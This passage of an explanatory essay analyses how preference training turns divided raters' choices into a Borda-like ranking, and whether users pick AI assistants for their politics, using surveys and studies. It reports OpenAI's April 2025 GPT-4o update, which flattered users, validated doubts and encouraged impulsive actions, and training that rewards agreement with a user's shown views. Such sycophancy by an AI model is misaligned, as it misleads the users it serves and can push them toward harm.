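3. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point.

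The outcome is a policy, which in this field means the probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of turning scores into predictions about comparisons. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, then

chance that a rater prefers a to b = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)).

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training searches for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. If 75% of raters chose a over b and there were no other answers, the fitted gap would be about 1.1.

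That 75% could mean that every rater leans toward a but sometimes picks b, or that three quarters of the raters always want a and the rest always want b. The formula gives the same scores in both cases because it assumes a single set of preferences with some noise. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) call the person the scores describe a "mythical user".

### Which voting rule is it?

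Raters disagree, and the reward model usually has no information about who they are. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that in this case the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons an answer wins, averaged over all the other answers. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen at random with equal probability, and a reward model that can give any score to any answer.

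When the scores fit as well as possible, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the answers in the same order as their actual average win rates.

This order can differ from what a majority wants. Suppose raters compare a full answer (A), a hedged answer (B) and a refusal (C), and 51% of them prefer A to B and B to C, while the other 49% prefer B to C and C to A.

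| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full | – | 51% | 51% | 51% | 0 |
| B, hedged | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% | 0.71 |
| C, refusal | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% | −0.80 |

These preferences are single-peaked on a line from A to C, and the median rater is at A, so A wins a majority vote by Black's theorem. Preference training favours B instead. The fitted scores imply that B would beat A 67% of the time, although B narrowly loses to A. No set of scores can match all three win rates, and the fit gets the close contest between A and B wrong because doing so brings it nearer to B's 100% win rate against C.

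The last step of training then magnifies B's lead. Suppose the model starts by giving each answer a third of the time. If the penalty for moving away from that starting point is strong (a weight of 1 in the usual formula), the model ends up giving B 58% of the time. With a weaker penalty (a weight of 0.2), it gives B 97% of the time.

This can also happen with a larger majority. With the same two rankings, B has the higher average until more than two thirds of the raters support A. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank colours. Three of them put blue first, but red has the higher Borda count.

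The pull is toward answers that most people tolerate, and these need not be cautious. If A were a refusal and C a reckless answer, the same percentages would favour something less cautious than the majority wanted. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that models may feel like "the safe average" partly because of the mathematics of training, and not only because of deliberate safety work. That is plausible, but the theorem does not show how much of any real assistant's blandness comes from the mathematics.

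Sometimes the choice of voting rule makes no difference. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if raters differ only by random noise of the same kind for every answer, the fitted scores rank answers by their average value to people. When the disagreement has a pattern, the scores may not follow that average. In their example, a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from mostly high-income students. Information about a grant for low-income students mildly bores the majority and matters enormously to the minority. Because a comparison records only which answer someone preferred, not how strongly, training teaches the assistant to mention the grant less.

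### The answers on the ballot

In the three-answer example, nobody ranks the refusal first, but its presence decides whether training favours A or B. Without it, A beats B by 51 to 49. If raters see answers drawn at random, B overtakes A once the refusal comes up only about 4% as often as each of the others.

A less artificial case uses the committee of five from the discussion of Black's theorem, whose members' favourite points on the scale of strictness are 10, 30, 40, 70 and 90. Suppose each member compares every pair of answers at 10, 40, 55 and 90. The median member's favourite, 40, wins 10 of its 15 contests and 55 wins 9, so the Borda count agrees with the median. Now add two even stricter answers, at 95 and 98. The answer at 55 wins 17 of its 25 contests and the one at 40 wins 16. Training would now favour 55, although no member has changed their mind and the committee would still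 choose 40 over 55 by three votes to two.

This matters because the model usually writes the answers that raters compare. A model that tends to be cautious will give raters many cautious answers to compare, and in this example those answers move the winner toward caution. Raters also can't choose an answer that never appears. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that people's preferences vary far more than leading models' answers do, so the usual ways of collecting comparisons miss this variety, even on values that follow familiar political divides. Collecting more varied answers helped standard training methods learn these preferences.

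Raters can also gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences. If the 51% who want A falsely rank the refusal above the hedged answer, the average win rates become 51% for A, 49% for B and 50% for C, so A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators could influence a model in this way. It would take coordination, and paid raters may have little reason to try, but an organised group of users might.

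### Other ways to count

All of this is avoidable, because the voting rule comes from the loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs other loss functions that correspond to other voting rules. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) fits a separate reward for each rater and takes the median of the results, which limits what any one rater can gain by misreporting.

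Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy would beat, on average, in direct comparisons. If one answer beats every other and nothing else limits the policy, this method chooses that answer. In the example, it would choose A. With single-peaked preferences, it would choose the median rater's favourite, by Black's theorem, so a provider that wanted that answer could get much closer to it with this method than with the standard one.

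*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that even RLHF, the standard method, respects majorities when a single rater judges each pair. The data then show which answer won each comparison but not by how much. An answer that wins all its comparisons has a perfect average, so B's lopsided victory over C is no longer a problem. But that rater may disagree with the majority. In the example, a randomly chosen rater would pick A over B only 51% of the time.

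The same paper cites a finding that when a large pool of raters has preferences of a general kind, majority preferences are almost certain to contain a cycle somewhere. If a cycle covers all the leading answers, there is no majority winner. Whether opinions lie along a line therefore matters as much for raters as for voters.

### How badly can one policy serve a divided public?

Gölz and colleagues measure lost satisfaction by what they call distortion, which is the highest average satisfaction that any permitted policy could achieve divided by the average that the trained policy achieves. A distortion of 2 means that people could have been twice as satisfied on average. They then ask how large distortion can get in the worst case.

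In their model, each person's satisfaction with an answer lies between 0 and 1. People choose between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry formula, and a number β measures how reliably their choices follow their preferences. If someone would pick their least favourite answer over their favourite 1% of the time, β is about 4.6. The main results apply to a single prompt and unlimited data. If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

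(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.34 when β is 4.6.

The proof uses a population whose comparisons give no information about which answer is best. Suppose 19% of people get a satisfaction of 1 from one answer and nothing from the rest. The other 81% get nothing from that answer and 0.1 from each of the rest. With β at 4.6, every comparison splits evenly, because the minority's strong preference cancels the majority's weak one. The first answer gives an average satisfaction of 0.19 and the others about 0.08, but no method of counting the comparisons can identify the better answer.

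Nash learning always achieves the best possible guarantee, and RLHF does worse. When the policy can move any distance from the starting model, RLHF's worst case is above 2.34 but no higher than about 5.5 at the same β. When the policy has to stay close to the starting model, as it does in practice, the worst case can grow exponentially with β. If the two answers in a comparison are not drawn independently, the worst case has no limit. These results also cover direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model.

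The exponential result comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model can give. Suppose 95% of people value answer Z at 1, X at 0.22 and Y at 0, while the other 5% value only Y, at 1. Z appears in the comparisons a hundred times as often as X or Y, perhaps because another model wrote most of the answers. Because a few people strongly prefer Y, it beats Z slightly more often than X does. Y therefore gets a higher score than X, even though X would beat Y about 70% of the time if the two were compared directly. The error does no harm if the model can learn to give Z. But if the model almost never writes Z and has to stay close to its original behavior, it gives Y, which satisfies people about a quarter as much as X would.

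In this case the standard method serves a small minority at the majority's expense, while in the admissions example it did the opposite. The theory therefore predicts only that the outcome can be a poor guide to what people want, not that it will generally drift toward the majority or the middle.

These are worst cases, and ordinary losses may be much smaller. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated training with people's ratings of four coffees. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, which fell to 1.08 when the policy could depend on the user's group. The experiment gives only a rough idea of the scale, because tastes in coffee may divide people less sharply than abortion does and because it used a better method than the standard one.

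### Who votes?

The median in Black's theorem is the median of the people who vote, and the people whose judgements train an assistant may be quite unlike its users. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the raters are paid annotators, often crowdworkers or contractors. Because they work under shared conditions, their judgements may be correlated, so a thousand judgements can contain less information than a thousand independent votes.

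The provider also decides who qualifies as a rater and what to ask. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists the choices, including whether raters should represent the wider population and whether to remove those who often give unexpected answers. It finds that companies make these choices very differently and often give only some of their reasons, or none. Removing raters for unexpected answers can get rid of careless work, but on a divisive subject it can also take the vote away from a minority.

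Raters often apply the provider's guidelines instead of their own tastes, which makes them more like jurors than voters. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta trained conversational characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta regularly asked its annotators whether a response was a needless refusal, a question that collects evidence against refusals. If a company asked the same raters to spot dangerous answers instead, it would collect evidence in favour of refusals and could end up with a stricter assistant.

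Some providers replace many of the human judgements with written principles. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, a model criticises and revises answers according to a list of principles. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle as a voter. One principle might favour the more helpful answer and another the less toxic one. The paper builds on *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), which studied reward models that score an answer only by adding up its weighted features. Such a model can give the lower score to an answer that every voter prefers, so an answer that is both more helpful and less toxic could lose.

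This cannot happen under the Borda count, but a real reward model can't assign every answer an arbitrary score. Training penalises large score gaps where the voters disagree, which limits the gaps the model can assign overall. Comparisons that are common, or that involve very different answers, account for most of those gaps, so the scores may fail to reflect a small difference on which everyone agrees. Hollender and Kraiczy show that more flexible formulas and small neural networks of fixed size can fail in the same way. Collecting comparisons evenly across all kinds of difference solves the problem in an idealised version of the simplest model. In any case, somebody at the company has to write the principles, and the median user has no vote on them unless the company asks.

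When a model does the judging, its own preferences also affect the result. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The differences persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on the same kind and amount of preference data. Two providers could therefore poll the same raters and still get different winners.

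Public leaderboards have a broader electorate. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how visitors to LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, write their own prompts and learn the models' names only after voting. The site chooses which models appear. Gölz and colleagues point out that it ranks them with the same Bradley-Terry fit, so the leaderboard is in effect a Borda election among models and has the same weaknesses. They are especially concerned that the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, because the ranking can depend heavily on which pairs people see.

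These votes can also influence training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that providers have unequal access to the site's data. In its experiment, a model won significantly more comparisons on a related test as the share of Arena data in its training rose from 0% to 30% and then 70%. A provider can therefore move its model toward the tastes of Arena visitors, who chose to compare chatbots and may not resemble the people who use the provider's assistant at work.

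Counting users' own reactions as votes may still leave many users unrepresented, because few react. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's assistant partly on the heart symbol that users can attach to a reply. About one message in a thousand received a heart. Hearts were concentrated in uses such as personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the AI, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly. Someone who wants a spreadsheet formula may be satisfied with the reply and never send a heart.

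Han and colleagues combined a reward for predicted heart reactions with rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3). In a live test, giving hearts a weight of 0.1 raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Helpfulness and safety scores fell, and the most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. When training optimized too strongly for hearts, the model learned to sign off with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

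The heart-based reward also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely react warmly to being refused. Filtering the data barely helped, so Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to offset this. How much such an assistant refuses therefore depends partly on how heavily the company weights users' reactions relative to its own safety rules.

### Rating an answer to your own question

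Raters who judge other people's conversations and users who react to the replies they get both express preferences, but their feedback trains different behaviour. Suppose 60% of users support a policy and 40% oppose it. Each user gives a thumbs-up to 80% of the answers that agree with them, 20% of those that disagree and 60% of balanced ones. The table shows how often each kind of answer would get a thumbs-up.

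| Answer | User's view unknown | User has shown support | User has shown opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the policy | 56% | 80% | 20% |
| Opposes the policy | 44% | 20% | 80% |
| Balanced | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The balanced answer does best until the conversation contains a clue about the user's view, after which agreeing with the user does best. The reward model can pick up such clues because its input includes the conversation as well as the reply. In Meta's experiment, that input included up to ten earlier turns. One large election then becomes many small ones, each among people who have revealed similar views.

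Third-party raters have no such connection to the user. If 60% of them support the policy, that share is the same whatever the user thinks. Unless they are instructed to reward agreement with the user, their scores would resemble the first column in every conversation and favour one answer for everybody. Third-party ratings can therefore produce something like the compromise candidate of an election, while users' own ratings encourage accommodation, in which the assistant shifts its answer toward the views the user has shown. Many training systems use both, so the result depends on the balance between them.

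### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI upset this balance in the spring of 2025. On April 24 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company responded by changing the system prompt on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

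OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its published rules and popular with users. One update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and it believes that the added signal and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In some cases, the assistant's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

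This is consistent with the difference between third-party ratings and users' own, but it doesn't isolate the effect of who gives the ratings. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish results for the thumbs signal alone. In its account, OpenAI also doesn't identify who or what supplied the primary signal.

OpenAI also treated users' preferences like votes when it decided to release the new version. It gave the model to a small number of users before the launch, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI put the mistake down to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

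OpenAI withdrew the update even though it had done well in user tests, so the company was not simply trying to maximise approval in those tests. It may have concluded that flattery would drive users away later, since feedback after the launch contributed to the reversal. It also said that interpreting feedback correctly was its own responsibility, and promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block future releases even when user tests looked good.

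OpenAI also acknowledged that, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, no single default could suit everyone. It planned to look for more democratic ways of gathering opinions about the default. It also planned to let users choose among several personalities, which would make the default matter less, however well it reflected those opinions.

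## Do users choose an assistant for its politics?

Voters punish a candidate for an unpopular position by voting for someone else. Competition can pull assistants toward the median user's politics in the same way only if users notice an assistant's stances, object to them, and switch to a rival because of them. Someone who dislikes an answer about gun control but keeps using the app for help with spreadsheets puts no pressure on the provider.

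People notice a slant when researchers ask about it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a test in which an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty because it denies people a second chance. The answer left out victims' families and deterrence, and users perceived it as left-leaning. Sensitivity to slant also depends on the user. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), a study of a chatbot that gives voting advice, a participant's odds of perceiving bias rose 32% with each step to the right on the political scale. If one in five people at some point on the scale saw bias, about one in four would see it one step further right.

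### How much do people mind?

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, measured how people react to answers that do or don't take their side. They chose 20 disputed American issues and took ten questions about each from Reddit, some neutral and some highly charged. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick answered every question in their default manner. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and took neither side.

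The researchers then recruited 7,434 Americans. Each participant gave their position on four issues and read one AI answer on each issue, without knowing which model had written it. They rated how much they agreed with seven statements about each answer, such as "I approve of this AI response". The resulting dataset, PARETO, contains 208,152 ratings. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 (strong disagreement with the approval statement) to 1 (strong agreement), where 0.5 is neutral.

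| Answer | Approval from the more conservative side | Approval from the more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People slightly preferred answers that took their side. Approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower on average, or about a quarter of one step on the five-step rating scale. The two sides' approval of balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. Every model's default answers leaned liberal except Grok's, and GPT's leaned furthest. Liberals liked GPT's default answers almost as much as answers written specifically for their side.

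Some reactions were much stronger than the average. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when they got a balanced answer instead of one on their side, and on police funding, liberals' approval fell by 14%. Some people object to any mention of the other side. One participant responded to a balanced answer with "There is no place for school vouchers, period." Such reactions were rare, though. Participants gave very low ratings to 4% of balanced answers, compared with 14% of one-sided ones.

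Stray and colleagues use these ratings to define political neutrality as *maximum equal approval*. They first exclude any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. From the remaining answers, which economists call the Pareto frontier, they then pick the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

Suppose three answers get approval of 80 and 40, 60 and 60, and 69 and 68 from the two sides. The second is even, but both sides prefer the third, so the second is not on the frontier and the third has maximum equal approval. Grok's default answers resemble the second. The two sides approved of them almost equally, but these answers were on the frontier for only 5% of the issues, compared with 85% for the balanced answers. The balanced answer had maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other type of answer had it on more than three.

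Participants also rated the statement "I would use this AI to answer a question in the future". They agreed with it less than with the statement about approval, but the two ratings were strongly correlated, and balanced answers still averaged above 0.60 with both sides. Stray and colleagues infer that a neutral assistant could be commercially viable. That seems reasonable, but participants gave these ratings after reading a single answer of about 150 words to somebody else's question. They did not choose between two assistants, pay for one or give one up. A small loss of approval might decide which of two otherwise identical assistants people choose, but it would hardly matter if one assistant were much better at writing code.

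### Presenting both sides is not taking the median position

Neither a balanced answer nor a refusal to take a position endorses the median person's view, though a balanced answer might look like the centrist behaviour that median-voter logic predicts. A balanced answer on abortion, for example, presents the case for each side without defending any compromise between them.

Maximum equal approval also doesn't depend on how many people are on each side. If 90% of the public supports a policy, the median person does too, but the answer with maximum equal approval still has to satisfy the other 10% as well as it satisfies the 90%.

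A provider that wanted the highest average approval would often do best to present both sides, even if most of its users agreed with one another. In the PARETO averages, taking the majority's side instead of giving a balanced answer gains 0.06 in approval from each person in the majority and loses 0.21 from each person in the minority. If m is the majority's share of users, taking sides pays only when

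0.06 × m > 0.21 × (1 − m),

which requires a majority of more than 78%. In a straight vote between the two answers, a majority of 51% would be enough if everyone voted for the answer closest to their own view. Even-handed assistants are therefore consistent with providers trying not to annoy anyone, much as the scoring in preference training can favour an answer that most raters tolerate over the one a narrow majority wants.

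### Which assistants do people use?

If politics decided which assistant people used, assistants with similar politics should attract similar numbers of users, other things being equal. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in February 2026. The first column of figures below comes from the same survey, as published in Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). The second comes from a survey that Ipsos (2026) conducted in early March with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI.

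| Assistant | Adults who ever use it | Adults who used it in the past week |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% | 31% |
| Gemini | 24% | 21% |
| Copilot | 17% | 11% |
| Meta AI | 14% | 8% |
| Grok | 8% | 5% |
| Claude | 6% | 3% |

ChatGPT had about seven times as many users as Claude, although the models behind them give similar answers to most political questions. Familiarity and convenience are more plausible reasons than politics for choosing an assistant. ChatGPT made chatbots famous, and Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI come built into products people already have from Google, Microsoft and Meta.

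Many people use more than one assistant. The shares in the Pew survey, including 3% for Character.ai, add up to 116% of adults, but only 49% use any chatbot, so the average user has about 2.4 of them. At least 19% of adults must use both ChatGPT and Gemini, since 44% use ChatGPT and 24% use Gemini. That is nearly two in five chatbot users. A dissatisfied user can therefore take a political question to another assistant and keep using the first for everything else, so the provider may lose only a few questions.

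It is less clear whether people use different assistants for different tasks. Morning Consult's *Our Best Intel*, which tracks consumers' views of AI brands, reports that people associate some brands with specific jobs, such as ChatGPT and Grammarly with rewriting and Canva with creating content. These associations don't show that people use one brand for one job and a rival for another. They also concern what the tools are good at, not how cautious or left-wing they are.

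Politics is a small part of what people want from AI assistants. About four in ten adults in Gottfried and colleagues' survey used chatbots to search for information, and 38% of employed adults used them at work, but only 13% used them for news. According to *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 60% of Democrats, 54% of Republicans and 68% of independents said they were very unlikely to use AI to learn about candidates in the midterms. People who rarely ask an assistant about politics have few chances to find out that they dislike its answers.

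### Do Democrats and Republicans use different assistants?

National surveys show little sorting by party. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots. EMI, a company that supplies survey participants, found in its consumer survey *From I've Heard of That to I Use It* that 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats had recently used ChatGPT, and that the platforms ranked in the same order whatever people's politics. At work, Democrats use AI slightly more. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) reports that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used it at work at least weekly in late 2025.

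If providers competed for approval of their political answers, this even split should worry OpenAI. In the PARETO averages, GPT's default answers get 0.03 more approval than balanced ones from liberals and 0.08 less from conservatives. The default answers therefore earn more approval overall only if at least 73% of users are on the liberal side. Liberals are unlikely to make up that large a share of ChatGPT's American users, so OpenAI could probably have raised its average approval among them by making its answers more balanced. But it may have had little reason to do so if few users leave over such answers.

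Grok is the clearest exception to the lack of political sorting among users. On X, which has the same owner as Grok, users can check a claim by tagging either Grok or Perplexity, an AI search service, in a reply. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of more than 1.5 million such requests in English between February and September 2025. It also cites a finding that the people asking Grok were disproportionately Republican and those asking Perplexity disproportionately Democratic. Switching between the two takes only a few keystrokes, so even a mild political preference could determine the choice. The requests are also public, and some people may want an answer that their opponents will find hard to dismiss or that their own side will applaud.

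Surveys find more partisan sorting among political professionals than among the public. *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (AAPC, 2026) reports which tools 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants used in March.

| Assistant | Democratic consultants | Republican consultants |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 77% | 67% |
| Gemini | 48% | 56% |
| Claude | 45% | 34% |
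| Copilot | 16% | 33% |
| Grok | 5% | 25% |

With only about 96 consultants from each party, the gaps in the first three rows could be due to chance. The gaps for Grok and Copilot are too large for that. Copilot's is almost as wide as Grok's, even though Microsoft does not sell Copilot as a conservative product. Party differences can therefore arise without anyone choosing an assistant for its stances, for example if Republican firms use different office software.

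A smaller survey found larger partisan differences. Campaigns and Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* reports that 82% of Democrats favoured Claude and 74% of Republicans favoured ChatGPT, while about 45% of Republicans and 4% of Democrats used Grok. The survey covered only 68 campaign professionals, according to *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, so the 4% was one person. More than half of the Republicans also used Claude. The ChatGPT result contradicts the consultants' survey, in which Democrats were the heavier users. In both surveys, Grok's users were mostly Republican, but the evidence that Claude is popular with Democrats is weaker.

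Even a political party may choose an assistant for practical reasons. The Democratic National Committee bars its staff from using ChatGPT and Claude but allows Gemini. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), an official explained that Gemini integrates well with the committee's existing tools.

Ordinary users may sort only weakly by politics partly because their own views are mixed. Most PARETO participants took the liberal side on some of their four issues and the conservative side on others. Grok's default answers were also mixed, in that liberals approved of them more than conservatives did on abortion and less on deportation. Someone who wanted the assistant closest to their politics would often have no obvious choice.

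### When the only difference is politics

Experiments can remove price, quality and habit from the choice. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) describes two fact-checking chatbots built on the same OpenAI model. One drew on left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect a left-leaning outlook, and the other was its right-leaning counterpart. In the paper's second study, 293 Americans chose which bot to use to check eight political headlines. Nobody told them that the bots were liberal or conservative, but they saw examples of each bot's sources, such as The Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other.

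Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates. Among conservatives, 64.2% chose the right-leaning one. Many people will therefore choose an assistant by its politics when the products are otherwise the same. But more than a third of conservatives chose the left-leaning bot, perhaps because they considered its sources more reliable.

The moderates' choice fits the Comparative Midpoints Model. With no centrist bot available, they had to decide which of the two was nearer to their own views, and most chose the left-leaning one. Only 36% of the participants were conservative, so the left-leaning bot must have been chosen by more than 60% of all participants. It would have won an election between the two without being at the median. Listing different news outlets might have moved the perceived midpoint and changed the result.

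People still listened to the bot they probably would not have chosen. In He and colleagues' first study, 412 participants used both bots. When a bot correctly confirmed a true headline, trust in it rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale. The bot's political distance from the user made only a small difference for true headlines and no detectable difference for false ones. An assistant whose politics differ from the user's can therefore remain useful, which weakens the motive to replace it.

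Other experiments also find that people prefer views like their own but tolerate opposing ones. *In Search of Vivid Deliberation or Reinforcing Echo?* found only limited evidence that people word their questions to ChatGPT to get answers they agree with. But participants rated answers that contradicted their views as the least credible, and they selected more arguments that supported those views. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) gave partisans a choice between a conversation with the other side and an unpleasant task, reflecting on their own death. They were more willing to talk when the partner was an AI than when it was a person.

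### Assistants sold on their politics

Some companies sell an assistant on its politics. Elon Musk's company presents Grok as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Gab, a social network popular with the far right, offers a model called Arya, and Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, offers Truth Search. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested these three in 2025 alongside ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, using the Political Compass and a Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types. Such quizzes measure political stance crudely, but they can still show whether a product's answers roughly match its advertised politics.

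Arya scored as the most conservative of the seven assistants on both tests. It rated Democrats at 20 out of 100 and Republicans at 70, while nearly all the others rated the parties equally or declined to rate them. It was also unreliable. When the researchers asked each question three times, Arya's answers varied on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes garbled the answer options.

Truth Search cited conservative outlets almost exclusively but scored as liberal on both tests, probably because it runs on Perplexity's general-purpose system. Anyone who chose it for its politics got conservative sources but fairly ordinary chatbot opinions.

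Grok was in between. It had moved to the right on the Political Compass since earlier tests, but Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". Brookings also reports that in July 2025, Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised to "fix" it in the morning. The version released the next day named low birth rates instead. Musk's displeasure was enough to change Grok's position, without any sign that customers had left.

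Musk's company used its model to write Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that it presents as less biased than Wikipedia but that seems more polarised. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans but only about half the Democrats, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. Grokipedia placed the most conservative politicians further right, and the most liberal ones further left, than Wikipedia did. A competitor trying to please the median reader would be more likely to soften such contrasts.

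Brookings argues that building conservative alternatives or giving in to political demands for "neutrality" would not solve the problem of bias, because either would further divide people into separate sources of information. It recommends better safeguards, more varied human raters and a shared industry standard for measuring political bias. The worry about division is reasonable if many people move to partisan assistants, but so far the movement looks modest. Morning Consult found that awareness of Grok rose by 7.5 percentage points to about 38%, while active use rose by only 1.5 points. Still, the 8% of adults who use Grok amount to some 20 million people, easily enough to sustain a niche product. Some of them may use it because it is built into X, not because of its opinions.

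### Objecting to the company instead of its answers

People can also choose or reject an assistant because of the company behind it, and they seem to judge the company separately from the assistant's political answers. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of company reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, according to Axios. Yet GPT had the most liberal default answers in PARETO, and conservatives like its political answers less than liberals do. If a company's reputation affects people's choice of assistant, its effect may be the opposite of the answers' effect.

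Boycotts tend to target companies for what they do. In February 2026, a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given money to a political committee that supports Trump. OpenAI could not have met that complaint by retraining ChatGPT to answer political questions differently.

Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration is a similar test. Anthropic refused to lift safeguards against using its technology for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the dispute was national news by the end of February. Epoch AI found that the share of adults who had used Claude in the past week rose from 3.0% in early March to 4.4% in mid-March, and was 4.3% in early April. Claude was the only service in its surveys with a statistically significant upward trend.

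Politics may explain this rise, but the evidence is weak. Only 50 to 90 people in each wave used Claude, and the trend is no longer significant after a correction for testing ten services at once. The surveys also didn't ask why people had started using it. Some may have admired Anthropic's refusal, while others may have heard of Claude for the first time or wanted it for coding. The reputation poll also found little partisan divide over Anthropic, whose scores among Democrats and Republicans differed by just 1 point. Even if admiration for the company explained the whole rise, that would not show that users were choosing the assistant whose political answers they preferred.

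### The protests over GPT-4o

A small group of users can sometimes change what a provider offers. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o. Many users protested that the new model felt colder, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers.

A vote among all of ChatGPT's users would probably not have produced this result, since most of them had no strong attachment to the old model. The protesters cared a great deal, and many were paying customers. OpenAI could also satisfy them by offering GPT-4o as an option while keeping GPT-5 as the default, whereas a candidate can't run on two platforms at once.

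The concession was temporary. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. If that figure includes people on the free version, who couldn't select the model, it understates the model's popularity among those who could. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1% may still have been hundreds of thousands of people. They protested again, but OpenAI retired the model on February 13. By then the company also faced lawsuits that blamed GPT-4o for serious harm to users, so low usage may not have been its only reason.

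The protesters wanted a warm personality back, not a political position. Someone who has talked to the same model every day for months may find it hard to replace, but someone who dislikes an assistant's answer about taxes can ignore it or ask another assistant. Political stances would have the same effect on a provider only if about as many users cared about them as strongly.

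## Can one assistant take a different position for each user?

An election candidate has one platform for the whole electorate, but an assistant can answer each user differently. A provider whose assistant does this can cover a range of positions on the line instead of choosing a single point.

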